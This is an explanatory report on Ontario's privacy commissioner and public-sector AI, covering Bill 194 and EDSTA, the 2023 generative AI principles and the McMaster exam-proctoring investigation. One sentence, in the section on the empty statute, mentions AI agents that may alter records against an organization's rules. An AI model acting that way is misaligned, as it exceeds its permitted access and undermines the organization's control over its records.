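# Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector

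## The Commissioner's office and how it came to work on AI

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC) oversees privacy and access to information in the province's public bodies. The name refers to both the commissioner, currently Patricia Kosseim, and her staff. The IPC decides appeals when a public body refuses someone a document, investigates complaints about the handling of personal information, and comments on bills and government programs that affect privacy. The office dates from 1987, according to the IPC's *Role and Mandate*.

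The IPC has no separate mandate over artificial intelligence and came to the subject through its work on personal information. Ontario law now defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. In a hospital or a school, much of that input is personal information, and privacy law already governs how public bodies collect and use it. Since 2024 the IPC has argued that existing law is not enough. In the dispute over Bill 194, a provincial bill on cyber security and AI in the public sector, it asked for AI safeguards in the statute itself and for oversight independent of the government.

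### An officer of the Legislature

Under the Government of Ontario's *Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act* (1990), or FIPPA, the Legislative Assembly appoints the Commissioner. Kosseim does not report to the premier or to any minister. A panel with one member from each recognized party must first agree unanimously on the candidate, unless the Assembly unanimously consents to skip this step. A governing party therefore cannot use its majority to install its own choice. The Commissioner serves a five-year term and can serve one more if a panel agrees again. The Assembly can remove the Commissioner only for cause and by a vote of two thirds of its members. A board of the Assembly sets the salary. The Government of Ontario instructs public servants in its manual to comply with the IPC's orders and not to interfere with its powers.

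A dispute in the spring of 2026 shows this independence in practice. Premier Doug Ford's government proposed to take the records of ministers' offices out of FIPPA. Kosseim complained that nobody in the government had spoken with her office before announcing the change (Callan, 2026, *Watchdog urges Ontario to drop transparency overhaul before the ‘ink is dry’*). Ford accused her of politicizing the matter. Less than 24 hours later, her office posted a six-point rebuttal of his reasons for the change (Welsh, 2026, *Privacy commissioner challenges Doug Ford’s reasons for changing access-to-information rules*), which a deputy minister would be very unlikely to do.

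The bill passed anyway and received royal assent on 24 April 2026. The Government of Ontario's *Plan to Protect Ontario Act (Budget Measures), 2026* (2026), known as Bill 97, excludes most records held by ministers' offices from access requests, retroactive to 1 January 1988. It also blocks access requests for certain records that public bodies prepared or collected under the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024 (EDSTA), the AI and cyber security law enacted through Bill 194. The Commissioner can freely criticize a government, but she cannot stop the Legislature from changing the laws she applies.

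### Who falls under which law

The IPC oversees four privacy laws. Which of them applies to an AI system depends mostly on who is using it.

| Law | Bodies it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| FIPPA | Ministries, provincial agencies, colleges, universities, hospitals | A university |
| Municipal Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act (MFIPPA) | Municipalities, school boards, public libraries, transit commissions, municipal police boards | A school board |
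| Personal Health Information Protection Act (PHIPA) | Hospitals, clinics and other holders of health records | A family doctor's clinic |
| Part X of the Child, Youth and Family Services Act | Providers of child and family services | A children's aid society |

The categories overlap in places. FIPPA covers a hospital's administrative records, and PHIPA covers its patients' files. Local police come under MFIPPA because the Government of Ontario's *Municipal Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act* (1990) lists police service boards among its institutions. The Ontario Provincial Police come under FIPPA because they belong to a ministry.

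Most private companies are outside all four. When the office was choosing its priorities in 2020, federal law covered the province's businesses, and the office's *IPC Strategic Priority Setting Consultation* noted that Ontario was still only considering a private-sector privacy law of its own. This matters for AI because public bodies usually buy AI systems rather than build them. If a school board licenses a tutoring program that mishandles pupils' data, the IPC would normally pursue the school board, since the vendor answers mainly to the federal Privacy Commissioner.

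### Orders, advice and guidance

The IPC investigates and issues binding orders, advises on bills and programs, and publishes guidance. Its advice and guidance are not binding.

After an inquiry into an access appeal, the Commissioner must make an order that settles the issues, such as one requiring a ministry to release a document. The Commissioner has had a similar power over provincial bodies' privacy practices only since 1 July 2025. FIPPA now allows the Commissioner to review how an institution handles personal information and, on finding a contravention, to order its head to stop the practice, change it or destroy the information. Lerners' *Amendments to MFIPPA and FIPPA Passed* lists reviews and binding orders among the changes that Bill 97 makes to MFIPPA, which covers municipal bodies, and WeirFoulds' *Bill 97 Explained* gives 1 January 2027 as the date for the municipal privacy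 provisions. Until then, this review power does not extend to a city's or a school board's AI system. Even afterwards, it will cover only the handling of personal information, not other problems with the system.

In health care, the office can also impose monetary penalties. It first did so in 2025, when it ordered a doctor to pay $5,000 and the doctor's private clinic to pay $7,500 for using patient records without permission for financial gain, according to Law Times' *IPC says it expects steady government progress in implementing recommendations*.

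The Commissioner's advice on bills is not binding. FIPPA permits the Commissioner to comment on proposed legislation and government programs, and the IPC also makes submissions to the Legislature's committees. A few Ontario laws require a minister to consult the office before making certain regulations, but consultation is otherwise optional. The Government of Ontario encourages its staff to consult early, especially about new technologies whose effect on privacy is poorly understood, which include most AI projects. The best-known advice on AI is the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Written Submission on Bill 194* (2024), which Kosseim sent to the Legislature in June of that year. Among other things, the submission recommended that the minister be legally required to consult the IPC before making rules that affect privacy or access rights.

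The IPC also publishes guidance on how public bodies should behave. In 2025 it issued guardrails for police who search genetic genealogy databases to solve old crimes, and it rewrote its guidelines on removing identities from data. On 13 August 2026, the law firm DWW reported, it updated its guide to privacy impact assessments, which are written studies of privacy risks that a public body makes before it collects people's information. Statute requires provincial bodies to make these assessments now and municipal bodies to make them from January 2027, while the guide only explains how to do them well. But the IPC also decides complaints, so a public body that ignores the guide takes some risk.

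### Where AI sits among the priorities

Early in Kosseim's first term, the office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario asked the public and an advisory committee what it should focus on. The office then chose four priorities for 2021 to 2025: openness and privacy as government modernizes, the digital lives of children and young people, new technology in policing, and public trust in digital health care.

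AI is not on that list by name, but the priorities cover areas where public bodies use technology on people, and AI turned up in all of them. The first priority fits AI most closely. Its goal was to work with public institutions on what the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario called "bedrock principles and comprehensive governance frameworks" for digital technologies. The office later demanded much the same for AI in Bill 194. Under the law enforcement priority, the office also aimed for guardrails on new police tools. The children's priority covers the software that schools buy, and the health priority covers products such as AI scribes, which record a conversation between clinician and patient and draft the medical note.

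Kosseim still holds the office and began her second five-year term in 2025. Duball's *Kosseim reflects on state of play ahead of second Ontario IPC term* described her plans for it. AI became more prominent in the office's public demands in June 2025, around the start of her second term. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Information and Privacy Commissioner urges government to close regulatory gaps* (2025), issued with the annual report for 2024, called for regulations to fill the gaps that Bill 194 had left. It listed binding guardrails and independent oversight for public-sector AI first, ahead of cyber security, children's data and reform of the municipal law.

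AI has no higher priority in the 2026 documents than before, and none of the reported aims of the new strategic plan mentions it. Law Times' *Privacy commissioner will focus more on real-world impact under 2026–30 strategic plan* reports three pillars: advocacy, responsiveness and accountability. The four older subjects remain under advocacy, with slightly different wording. The police goal, for instance, now refers to guardrails for "next-generation technologies".

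The annual report for 2025 supports the same conclusion. Lexpert's *Ontario privacy commissioner highlights FIPPA, MFIPPA reforms in 2025 annual report* focuses mainly on the changes to privacy law and a surge in demand for government documents. Ontarians filed 84,400 access requests in 2025, up 20 percent, and the IPC opened nearly 2,300 appeal files, up 32 percent. The office must by law decide these appeals, while its AI policy work is mostly voluntary and has to compete with the growing caseload for staff time.

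### The generative AI principles of 2023

The office did much of its early AI work with other privacy regulators. FIPPA allows the Commissioner to consult other privacy commissioners so that protection is as consistent as possible. The federal government and each province and territory have their own such regulator, sometimes called an ombud. On 7 December 2023 the regulators jointly published principles for generative AI, which produces text, images, code or sound in response to a prompt. The federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, announced them at a symposium in Ottawa, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Canadian privacy regulators launch principles for responsible development and use* (2023).

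Parliament was debating an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act with mandatory rules for high-risk systems, but IT Business' *Canadian privacy czars release principles for responsible development of AI* explained that it was unlikely to take effect for several years. ChatGPT was already a year old, so in the meantime the regulators set out how existing privacy rules apply to the new tools.

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Ontario joins Canada’s privacy regulators to launch principles for the responsible development* (2023) summarizes the regulators' principles for generative AI. Anyone who develops, provides or uses the technology should have legal authority to collect and use personal information, and any consent they rely on should be valid and meaningful. They should be open about the privacy risks, take reasonable steps to keep inputs and outputs accurate, protect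 the data, and let people see and correct information about themselves. They should also limit the sharing of personal or confidential information, so a public servant using a chatbot should keep a client's file out of the prompt.

Developers have some extra responsibilities because they make choices that users inherit. The regulators wanted them to build privacy into the design of a tool and consider its effects on vulnerable and historically disadvantaged groups. They also recommended identifying content as AI-generated when it could have a significant impact on someone.

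The full text, *Principles for responsible, trustworthy and privacy-protective generative AI technologies*, also names uses that the regulators expected to treat as off limits. They include creating deepfakes and similar content for malicious purposes, such as intimate images of a real person without consent; using chatbots to nudge people into revealing personal information they would otherwise have kept private; and publishing false or defamatory material about an individual.

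All the regulators signed the document, so outsiders can't tell how much of it Ontario drafted. In her public statement at the launch, Kosseim emphasized that these technologies can "disproportionately affect" groups who already face systemic discrimination or bias, a concern that involves both privacy law and human rights law. This emphasis anticipated her later partnership with the Ontario Human Rights Commission, with which the IPC issued joint AI principles in January 2026.

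Lawyers differed slightly on the significance of the 2023 document. A law-firm note on Mondaq observed that the principles did not bind even the regulators themselves, but would probably influence their later decisions. In Canadian Lawyer's *Privacy Commissioner offers up principles for using and developing generative AI systems*, Charles Morgan of McCarthy Tétrault said the commissioners seemed to be "planting a stake in the ground" and claiming authority over the field.

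Events have fit Morgan's reading better. The federal AI act never became law because it was part of Bill C-27, which died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. That left privacy law to govern AI. MLT Aikins' *Canada’s new AI strategy and OPC Annual Report* reports that on 6 May 2026 a joint investigation found that OpenAI's initial training of ChatGPT had not complied with privacy law. Ontario was not part of that case. The federal commissioner's partners were Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, which have their own private-sector privacy laws. The IPC can join in when a public body is involved. Its first coordinated enforcement action, with Alberta in 2025, concerned a breach at the school software company PowerSchool that affected almost four million students, parents and teachers across 20 Ontario school boards.

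The regulators have since moved from general principles to particular sectors, and from interpreting existing law to calling for new legislation. At their annual meeting in Ottawa, the federal, provincial and territorial (FPT) privacy regulators adopted *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health and Health Research* (2026), a resolution dated 15 September. Their accompanying release, *Canada’s federal, provincial, and territorial privacy commissioners and ombuds* (2026), urges governments to legislate so that AI systems are privacy protective, valid and reliable, safe, human rights affirming, transparent and accountable. It also asks them to legally require AI governance frameworks for everyone who develops, buys or uses AI systems in health care.

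Those six requirements are almost the same as a list the IPC proposed in June 2024 as part of a purpose clause for Ontario's Bill 194. Similar lists were already circulating internationally, so the match is only weak evidence that Ontario shaped the national text.

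## The dispute over Bill 194: safeguards in the statute or in later regulations

The IPC commented on Ontario's plan for using AI, the Trustworthy AI Framework, three years before Bill 194 appeared. The government consulted the public on the plan from 7 May to 4 June 2021. The Government of Ontario's *Ontario’s Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework* lists three priorities: no AI in secret, AI use that people can trust, and AI that serves everyone in the province. These were policy commitments, which a government can change without the Legislature's approval.

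In May 2023 the IPC and the Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC) issued a joint statement calling on the government to adopt guardrails for AI. When Bill 194 followed a year later, the IPC complained in its submission that the bill's AI provisions contained none of the guardrails the two bodies had recommended.

### What the Act fixes and what it leaves open

Todd McCarthy, the Minister of Public and Business Service Delivery and Procurement, tabled Bill 194 on 13 May 2024. Its Schedule 1 became the Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (EDSTA). The Act covers nearly every public body in the province: all FIPPA institutions except the Legislative Assembly, all MFIPPA institutions, children's aid societies and school boards. It does not cover a family doctor's private clinic. Its definition of using AI is broad and includes a town clerk opening a free public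 chatbot at work or a university hiring a company to build an AI system.

Under sections 5 and 6, these bodies may have to tell the public about their AI use, set up an accountability framework, manage risks, put a person in charge of overseeing the system, and avoid prohibited uses. But each duty applies only to the bodies and in the circumstances that regulations specify. Cabinet makes those regulations, and the minister can add technical standards.

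Suppose a hospital uses software to rank the patients waiting in its emergency department. Until cabinet makes a regulation that names hospitals and describes this kind of use, EDSTA does not require the hospital to tell patients about the software or have anyone oversee it. The Act also contains no prohibitions.

The Act itself settles a few things, mostly in ways that protect public bodies. Under section 13, a decision stays valid even if the body broke the rules in making it, so a person who lost a benefit because of a prohibited system could not overturn the decision on that ground. Under section 12, the Act creates no private duty of care, so people cannot sue on that basis. The Act sets no penalties and gives the public no way to complain.

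### The government's case

McCarthy defended this design before the Standing Committee on Justice Policy on 14 November 2024, arguing that AI and cyber attacks change so quickly that the rules have to be "nimble and agile" (Legislative Assembly of Ontario, 2024). Cabinet can change a regulation without a vote in the Legislature, while a statute needs three readings and time on a crowded legislative agenda. Bill 194 took more than six months from tabling to royal assent.

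The minister also promised that the government would post proposed regulations publicly on the Ontario Regulatory Registry and involve the Commissioner's office. It would start with school boards, hospitals and children's aid societies, and would tailor the requirements to each sector while avoiding unnecessary burden or cost.

The breadth of the Act makes this argument stronger than McCarthy made it sound. He counted predictive spelling on a phone as basic AI. If the Act had imposed full duties from the start, every library and town hall in Ontario would have had to work out how those duties applied to autocomplete.

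McCarthy's evidence did not cover section 14, another part of the government's position. Under that section, any other Act or regulation prevails if it conflicts with EDSTA. A lax AI regulation therefore cannot weaken FIPPA or MFIPPA, and the IPC keeps whatever powers those laws give it.

Ontario's Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive, which took effect on 1 December 2024, requires ministries and provincial agencies to manage the risks of AI, disclose and report on their use of it, and give named officials responsibility. The government can fairly say that it put rules on itself first. But the Directive does not apply to hospitals, universities, school boards, municipalities or local police, which make many of the decisions that affect people most directly.

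### What the Commissioner wanted changed

The IPC's June 2024 submission was 37 pages long and contained 28 recommendations. Half concerned Schedule 1, and the rest dealt with the bill's amendments to FIPPA.

In Recommendation 1, the IPC asked for a purpose clause in the body of the Act. The bill's preamble expressed support for privacy and independent oversight, but a preamble creates no rights or duties, and courts vary in how much weight they give it. The IPC's clause would have limited personal information to what is necessary and proportionate, required AI to be reliable, safe and respectful of human rights, and called for compliance reviews independent of government. Canadian courts can set aside a regulation that is inconsistent with the purpose of its parent Act, so the clause would have put some limit on cabinet's regulations.

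In Recommendation 2, the IPC asked for the Act to acknowledge its independent oversight role. It objected that Schedule 1 left the government to supervise public bodies, including its own ministries, with no consequences for breaking the rules.

Recommendation 10 would have put the main principles for AI in the statute and left the details to regulations and technical standards. Under these principles, as the IPC described them, public bodies would have to test a system independently before adopting it, assess its likely harms and let people challenge its decisions. As a warning, the submission noted that the federal government had at first left most of the substance of its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act to regulations, but had to change its approach after heavy criticism.

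Under recommendation 11, stricter rules would apply to riskier systems, as they do in the European Union's AI Act. Christopher Parsons, the IPC's director of technology policy, told the committee that one might judge risk by how badly a system could affect someone's life and how easily the public body could undo the damage. Software that scores people for bail or cuts off their benefits can do serious harm that is hard to undo. A public body could deploy a tool with small and quickly reversible effects much sooner.

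Recommendation 12 asked for a list of banned uses in the Act itself. Section 5 lets cabinet ban uses by regulation, and the IPC supported that, but it thought some uses so plainly unacceptable that the Legislature should ban them at once. It took its examples from Article 5 of the EU's AI Act:

- subliminal techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to harm them;
- social scores that lead to unfair treatment;
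- facial recognition databases built by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- predictions that someone will commit a crime, based solely on profiling or personality traits.

In her speaking notes for the hearing, *Standing Committee on Justice Policy of the Legislative Assembly Re Bill 194*, Kosseim asked members to focus on recommendations 1, 2, 10 and 12 for AI. She left out recommendation 11, which is a little surprising because its risk tiers were the IPC's best answer to worries about burden.

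Recommendations 3 to 6 were about procedure. The IPC wanted the bill to mandate public consultation on regulations, modelled on Ontario's health privacy law, and to require the minister to consult its office. It also wanted the minister's directives published, because the bill exempted them from the usual publication rules. The enacted law allows such directives on cyber security and children's technology, but not on AI. Finally, the IPC proposed protecting employees who report violations, with fines of up to $5,000 for anyone who retaliates.

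### Flexibility and the empty statute

The IPC did not object to regulations as such. Kosseim told the committee that they suit a fast-moving field, and she wanted only the lasting principles and the clearest bans written into the Act itself. Aris Babikian, a government member, asked whether the government should have room to respond to a future nobody can foresee. Kosseim replied that it was hard to imagine a day when people would not want AI to be transparent, accountable and safe.

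Kosseim has the stronger argument on the principles. By 2026 public bodies were experimenting with AI agents, which can act inside an organization's databases and may alter records against its rules. A detailed statute from 2024 could easily have missed that problem, but a general requirement that systems be safe and that their users be accountable for them would have covered it.

McCarthy replied that the principles were already in the bill. This is partly true. Sections 5 and 6 refer to accountability, public information, risk and human oversight, but only as subjects on which cabinet may make rules. Neither section addresses whether a system works or discriminates. When the opposition member Chris Glover asked whether the minister would accept an amendment on human rights, McCarthy said that "the bill speaks for itself".

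The government's argument about cost is stronger. Independent testing is expensive, and a duty to test every AI system would apply to a village library as well as a large police force. Risk tiers would solve most of this problem, but someone has to write them, and the IPC's submission did not. There was a reasonable case for leaving the heavier duties to later regulations. The case for delaying a purpose clause or a ban on social scoring is much weaker, because neither would have cost the library anything.

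Most of the outside support Kosseim could cite was for putting guardrails in the statute. Kosseim named the OHRC, the Law Commission of Ontario, the Ontario Bar Association and Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa. Scassa had also proposed a purpose clause, which the IPC quoted in its submission. Scassa's support is the most awkward for the government because she chairs its AI Expert Working Group.

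Two witnesses who appeared alongside Kosseim liked the bill more than the IPC did but gave the minister only limited support on this point. Ali Abbas Mehboob Hirji of Computek College fully supported the bill but agreed that the principles belonged in legislation. Nabilah Chowdhury of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research wanted speed, little bureaucracy and a flexible law. She thought a principles-based approach would provide that flexibility, a view close to Kosseim's.

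### Who checks that public bodies comply

On oversight, McCarthy pointed to responsible government, under which the minister answers to the Legislative Assembly for how the Act works. McCarthy also told the committee that the legislative framework provided for the Commissioner to oversee and guide the implementation of the regulations. Later that morning, Kosseim said that Schedule 1 "makes no reference to my office at all", and the enacted text confirms this. McCarthy may have been thinking of Schedule 2, which strengthened the IPC's powers over personal information.

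A minister has some advantages as a supervisor. The province funds hospitals and school boards, so a minister can put pressure on them that a commissioner cannot. The IPC's expertise is in privacy, but an AI system can fail in ways that have little to do with privacy, such as giving bad medical advice.

But a minister also sits in cabinet with the colleagues whose ministries use AI, and has an interest in not finding embarrassing failures. The Legislature can hold the minister to account only if its members learn that something has gone wrong. EDSTA has no complaint process and no protection for whistleblowers, and Bill 97 now shields some EDSTA records from access requests, so an opposition member would have trouble knowing what to ask.

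Section 14 settles contradictions between EDSTA and other laws, but it cannot fill gaps where those laws have no rule. It may also confuse public bodies. Scassa warned that regulations could set lower standards than FIPPA or MFIPPA, so a school board might follow the regulation in good faith and still break the older law.

The IPC's arguments supported a stronger regulator than its own proposed clauses would have created. The clause it drafted for recommendation 2 would only have confirmed the powers it already held under the privacy laws. Its purpose clause called for independent review of compliance but did not name a reviewer. Even if the government had accepted both, no independent body would clearly have had the power to order a hospital to stop using an unreliable system that handled personal information properly. The IPC may have thought a modest clause had a better chance of passing.

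### Passage almost unamended

The committee accepted written submissions until 15 November 2024 and amendments until 19 November. Bill 194 passed third reading and received royal assent on 25 November, according to Fasken's *Ontario’s Public Sector Cyber Security Legislation Receives Royal Assent* (2024). That was eleven days after McCarthy and Kosseim testified.

Singh (2024), in *Privacy Commissioner*, cites Fasken's finding that the only significant change to the bill since first reading was to exclude the Legislative Assembly from the bodies it covers. The Act contains none of the IPC's AI amendments. Kosseim had told the committee that the government consulted the office extensively while drafting the bill. The government explained why it rejected some of the office's proposals but not others. In one case, it said the proposal fell outside the bill's scope.

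After the bill passed, Kosseim called it "arguably the most consequential bill of the current legislative session" and said its lack of transparency and explicit independent oversight should worry Ontarians. Kosseim also wrote that the bill mentioned none of the foundational principles for AI. That is slightly overstated, because section 5 refers to accountability and public information, but these references bind no one without a regulation.

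Kosseim was warmer in a later speech published by the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, crediting the government with laying a foundation for safe and responsible AI. By April 2026, the office seems to have become less patient. Urosevic (2026) reported in *Ontario’s AI Law is an ‘empty shell’, privacy watchdog warns* that Parsons, speaking at a cyber security conference, praised the government's effort as timely but called EDSTA "no more than an empty shell". Parsons advised public bodies to follow the privacy commissioners' principles in the meantime.

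### In force, with no AI rules

The Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025) brought sections 1 to 16 of EDSTA, including every section on AI, into force on 29 January 2025.

The first regulations came in March 2026, sixteen months after royal assent, and took effect on 1 July. Neither of them deals with AI, as Hicks Morley's *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026) pointed out. According to the Government of Ontario's guide, *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act*, hospitals, colleges, universities, school boards and children's aid societies must report critical cyber incidents within 72 hours of confirming them and assess their defences every two years. School boards must also notify families when they share a student's personal digital information with outside software. This rule depends on whether data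 is shared, so it could apply to an ordinary spreadsheet application as well as an AI tutoring program.

The government has not committed itself to an AI regulation. The Government of Ontario's *Using AI to better serve people in Ontario* says the government will keep consulting as it considers "potential requirements for the broader public sector". The OECD.AI Policy Navigator's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI policies, says the Act's expected benefits depend on whether "regulations are approved". The entry also argues for enabling legislation, on the grounds that a durable legal base lets a government refine the requirements as risks change. So far the government has used that flexibility for cyber security and children's data, but not to set AI requirements.

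Ontario's AI Industrial Strategy, released on 30 November 2026, is mainly about growth. *Ontario unveils AI strategy, new rules for data centres* (Casaletto, 2026) reports targets of more than 115,000 AI-related jobs and 500 new AI firms by 2031. The government also plans legislation that would let it impose surcharges on data centres for the electricity infrastructure they need. The Canadian Shield Institute, a policy think tank, found no commitment in the strategy to legislate on AI systems themselves (*Ontario AI Industrial Strategy*, 2026). It says the strategy relies instead on public-trust frameworks, including forthcoming ones on privacy, cyber security and responsible AI use. Cabinet could still regulate public-sector AI without a new law, because EDSTA already gives it that power.

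## What privacy law lets the Commissioner do about an AI system

Until cabinet makes an AI regulation, the IPC has to deal with AI systems through privacy law. Its investigation of exam software at McMaster University is a good test of how well that works. In January 2021, a student complained that the software was collecting personal data inappropriately. The student did not want the university to learn their name, so the IPC closed the complaint and opened its own investigation. Kosseim signed the resulting report, *Privacy Complaint PI21-00001*, on 28 February 2024, more than three years after the complaint.

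### The two programs

McMaster began using two programs from Respondus in 2020, when the pandemic ruled out in-person exams. LockDown Browser stops students from searching the web, opening files, copying text or sending messages during an exam. It collects only the student's name and course, a reason if the student ends the exam early, and some details if they ask for technical help.

The AI system, Respondus Monitor, captures an image of the student's identification, records video and sound throughout the exam, and tracks facial expression, posture, gaze and speech. An algorithm compares these with data from other recordings, including those of students taking the same exam, and flags behaviour that might indicate cheating. The instructor receives a report of the flags but needs permission from the university's Academic Integrity Office to see the video. McMaster told the IPC that only two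 investigations since 2020 had involved the recordings, and that both ended in misconduct charges.

McMaster kept the software after students returned to campus. Instructors could apply to use it if a course was accredited or mandatory, or if the class size or type of assessment called for it.

### Whether the university could collect the information

FIPPA lets a public body collect personal information on any of three grounds: a statute expressly authorizes the collection, the information is used for law enforcement, or the body needs the information to properly run an activity it has legal authority to carry out. McMaster relied on its founding statute, which lets its Senate hold exams and appoint examiners. Kosseim did not accept this as express authority, because the statute does not address what personal information the university may collect, so only the third ground remained.

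The leading case on that ground is *Cash Converters Canada Inc. v. Oshawa*, which the Ontario Court of Appeal decided in 2007. Under that decision, the activity must be lawful, and the public body must show that it needs each kind of information it collects. Information that is only helpful does not qualify, and if the body can achieve its purpose another way, it must do so.

Kosseim easily found the first step satisfied, because a power to hold exams includes a power to supervise them, and no law confines supervision to an exam room. LockDown Browser also passed the second step easily, since it collects about as much information as a student provides at an in-person exam. Monitor passed the second step on narrower reasoning. Kosseim accepted that the identification, biometric data and recordings were "technically necessary" because the software could not work without them. Instructors also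 needed the recordings to check the algorithm's flags.

This reasoning makes privacy law a weak filter for AI systems. It covers only what information the chosen tool needs, so almost any system would pass as long as it used everything it collected. *Cash Converters* seems to call for first considering whether the university could have supervised its exams another way. McMaster had used human proctors over Zoom for 34 students who needed accommodation in 2020–21, and for 32 the following year. Doing that for every online exam might have been impractical, but Kosseim did not work through the comparison. She limited her finding to this software and to "current law", and wrote that she still had concerns about the software's continued use.

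In response to a draft of the report, McMaster University claimed complete discretion to use online proctoring for administrative efficiency and commercial viability, "irrespective of necessity". Kosseim replied that the necessity rule applies regardless of how efficient or commercially attractive the software is.

However, the Legislature can remove the need to prove necessity by passing a law that grants a broad power to collect information, because express statutory authority is a separate ground for collection. Law Times' *Ontario information and privacy commissioner pushes back against pitched reforms* reports that Kosseim objected to one such proposal and called the government's use of these powers a "concerning" trend.

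### Notice, the vendor and the contract

McMaster did worse on the remaining steps. FIPPA requires a public body to tell people its legal authority for collecting their information, the main purposes, and how to reach an official who can answer questions. McMaster had published most of this, but students had to piece it together from several web pages. Kosseim found this inadequate for such sensitive information. The university had also left out a telephone number, which it added during the investigation.

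The vendor's own use of the recordings was more serious. Respondus could take random samples of video and audio to improve its product and share them with researchers under contract. It withheld names, courses and identification photos, and McMaster described the data as anonymized. Kosseim disagreed, because a recording of a student is personal information even without the student's name.

FIPPA generally allows a public body to use personal information only with consent, for the purpose it was collected for, or for a purpose the person might reasonably have expected. Students sitting an exam would not expect a company to use their information to develop its software, and they had no way to consent or opt out. Kosseim therefore found that this use contravened FIPPA. Respondus had said publicly that it did not use data from the European Union, California and certain other regions this way,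 so it could apparently have excluded Ontario students' data too.

Privacy law is strongest when an AI system is trained or improved on people's personal information. This is a use of that information, so FIPPA can restrict it without any AI-specific provision.

The contract was also inadequate. McMaster had signed a licence for LockDown Browser but produced no separate agreement for Monitor, so the standard terms on the company's website applied. Some of those terms were satisfactory, such as the university keeping ownership of the data and Respondus agreeing to delete the template of each student's face within two days of the exam. But the company treated sample recordings as de-identified data, and nothing required it to tell McMaster if the police or a government demanded a student's information.

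Kosseim recommended getting written undertakings on both points and deleting the data at least once a year. She also wanted McMaster to test whether uninstalling LockDown Browser removed it completely from a student's computer. If Respondus did not promptly agree to stop using recordings without consent, McMaster was to stop using Monitor until it had a better contract.

### Recommendations about the AI itself

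Kosseim then recommended seven additional safeguards that went beyond FIPPA, because Ontario had no binding law or policy specifically on public-sector AI at the time.

McMaster was to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, which examines harms such as discrimination and wrong decisions, and to consult students, especially those from marginalized groups. It was to let any student choose an in-person exam and give students an informal way to contest a flag before formal misconduct proceedings. The other safeguards were to check that the vendor, Respondus, had lawfully obtained its training data, to forbid it to train algorithms on students' information without their consent, and to keep monitoring the software for bias.

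Some evidence supported the concern about bias. Kosseim cited research suggesting that proctoring software flags people with darker skin more often. Respondus's own study had found more errors for the darkest skin tones in poor light. Some students with disabilities also move or speak involuntarily in ways that the software could flag. But Kosseim noted that findings under human rights law were outside her mandate. The IPC therefore had no power to rule that an AI system discriminated against students, even if it did.

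McMaster cooperated and, before the report was final, committed to using the federal Treasury Board's algorithmic impact assessment tool. According to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's case page, McMaster had implemented the recommendations to the office's satisfaction by 1 November 2024, and the office closed the file.

McMaster University could have refused to follow the Commissioner's recommendations. In her blog post *AI on campus*, Commissioner Kosseim wrote that "issuing recommendations is all I could do" under the law at the time. She did not doubt McMaster's good faith, but she thought Ontarians deserved more than a public body's goodwill.

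The same post mentions complaints about vending machines at the University of Waterloo, which a student had found were equipped for facial recognition. Kosseim would not discuss the case because her office was still looking into it. FIPPA's collection rules could apply even to a machine that analyzes a face without storing the image, because under those rules personal information includes unrecorded information. If such a machine did collect information about identifiable people on a university's behalf, the university would have to explain why the collection was necessary. That would be harder than justifying a camera in an exam, because a vending machine can sell snacks without collecting this information.

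### What changed in July 2025

Schedule 2 of Bill 194, the Government of Ontario's *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* (2024), gave the IPC much of the enforcement power it had lacked at McMaster. The schedule applies to provincial bodies, including universities.

Provincial bodies must now complete privacy impact assessments unless a regulation exempts them. Each assessment must explain why the body needs the personal information, what legal authority the body has, where the information comes from, who will see it, how long the body will keep it and how it will protect it. The body must update the assessment before significantly changing the purpose for which it uses or discloses the information, and it must give the Commissioner a copy of the assessment on request.

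A privacy breach can be the theft or loss of personal information, or its use or disclosure without authority. If a breach poses a real risk of significant harm, the institution must report it to the IPC and notify the people affected. Significant harm includes humiliation and damage to reputation as well as financial loss.

The Commissioner can review a body's practices after a complaint from someone who received such a notice, or if there is other reason to believe the body is breaking FIPPA's privacy rules. The body must cooperate and produce relevant records. The Commissioner can order it to stop or change a practice, adopt a different one, or return, transfer or destroy information. The Act limits orders to what is reasonably necessary for compliance, although the clause that sets this limit refers to the wrong subsection.

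In its submission on the bill, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario welcomed the assessments, breach reports and stronger enforcement as long overdue. It also supported a new power to share information with other Canadian privacy regulators, which helps when several are investigating the same company.

### What the IPC said was missing

Recommendations 15 to 28, the second half of the submission, asked for further changes, starting with a data minimization rule. The rule would bar public bodies from collecting, using or disclosing personal information if other information would serve the purpose, or more personal information than was reasonably necessary. Ontario's health privacy and child services laws already had such a rule, and Kosseim told the committee that all public institutions should meet the same basic standard.

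The government could reply that FIPPA already requires most collection of personal information to be necessary, but that argument is less convincing after McMaster. A data minimization rule would have pressed the university to explain why ordinary human supervision, without biometric analysis, would not have been enough. The university might still have won if the IPC had defined the purpose as automated proctoring.

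Recommendations 16 and 17 concerned impact assessments. The bill let a body collect information before putting safeguards in place if it could not put them in place earlier. The IPC wanted to allow this only when the privacy risks were low, and wanted bodies to update an assessment after any significant change, such as a longer retention period. As enacted, FIPPA requires an update only when the purpose changes, so a university could keep exam recordings for five years instead of one without revising its assessment.

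The IPC objected that the bill gave an express right to complain only to people who had received a breach notice. Recommendation 18 would have extended that right to anyone with reasonable grounds to believe someone had broken the privacy rules. Recommendation 19 would have let the Commissioner inspect premises and take evidence under oath, including from vendors. The IPC pointed out that FIPPA already gave it these powers in appeals over access to documents. It said it rarely used them but needed them when someone refused to cooperate.

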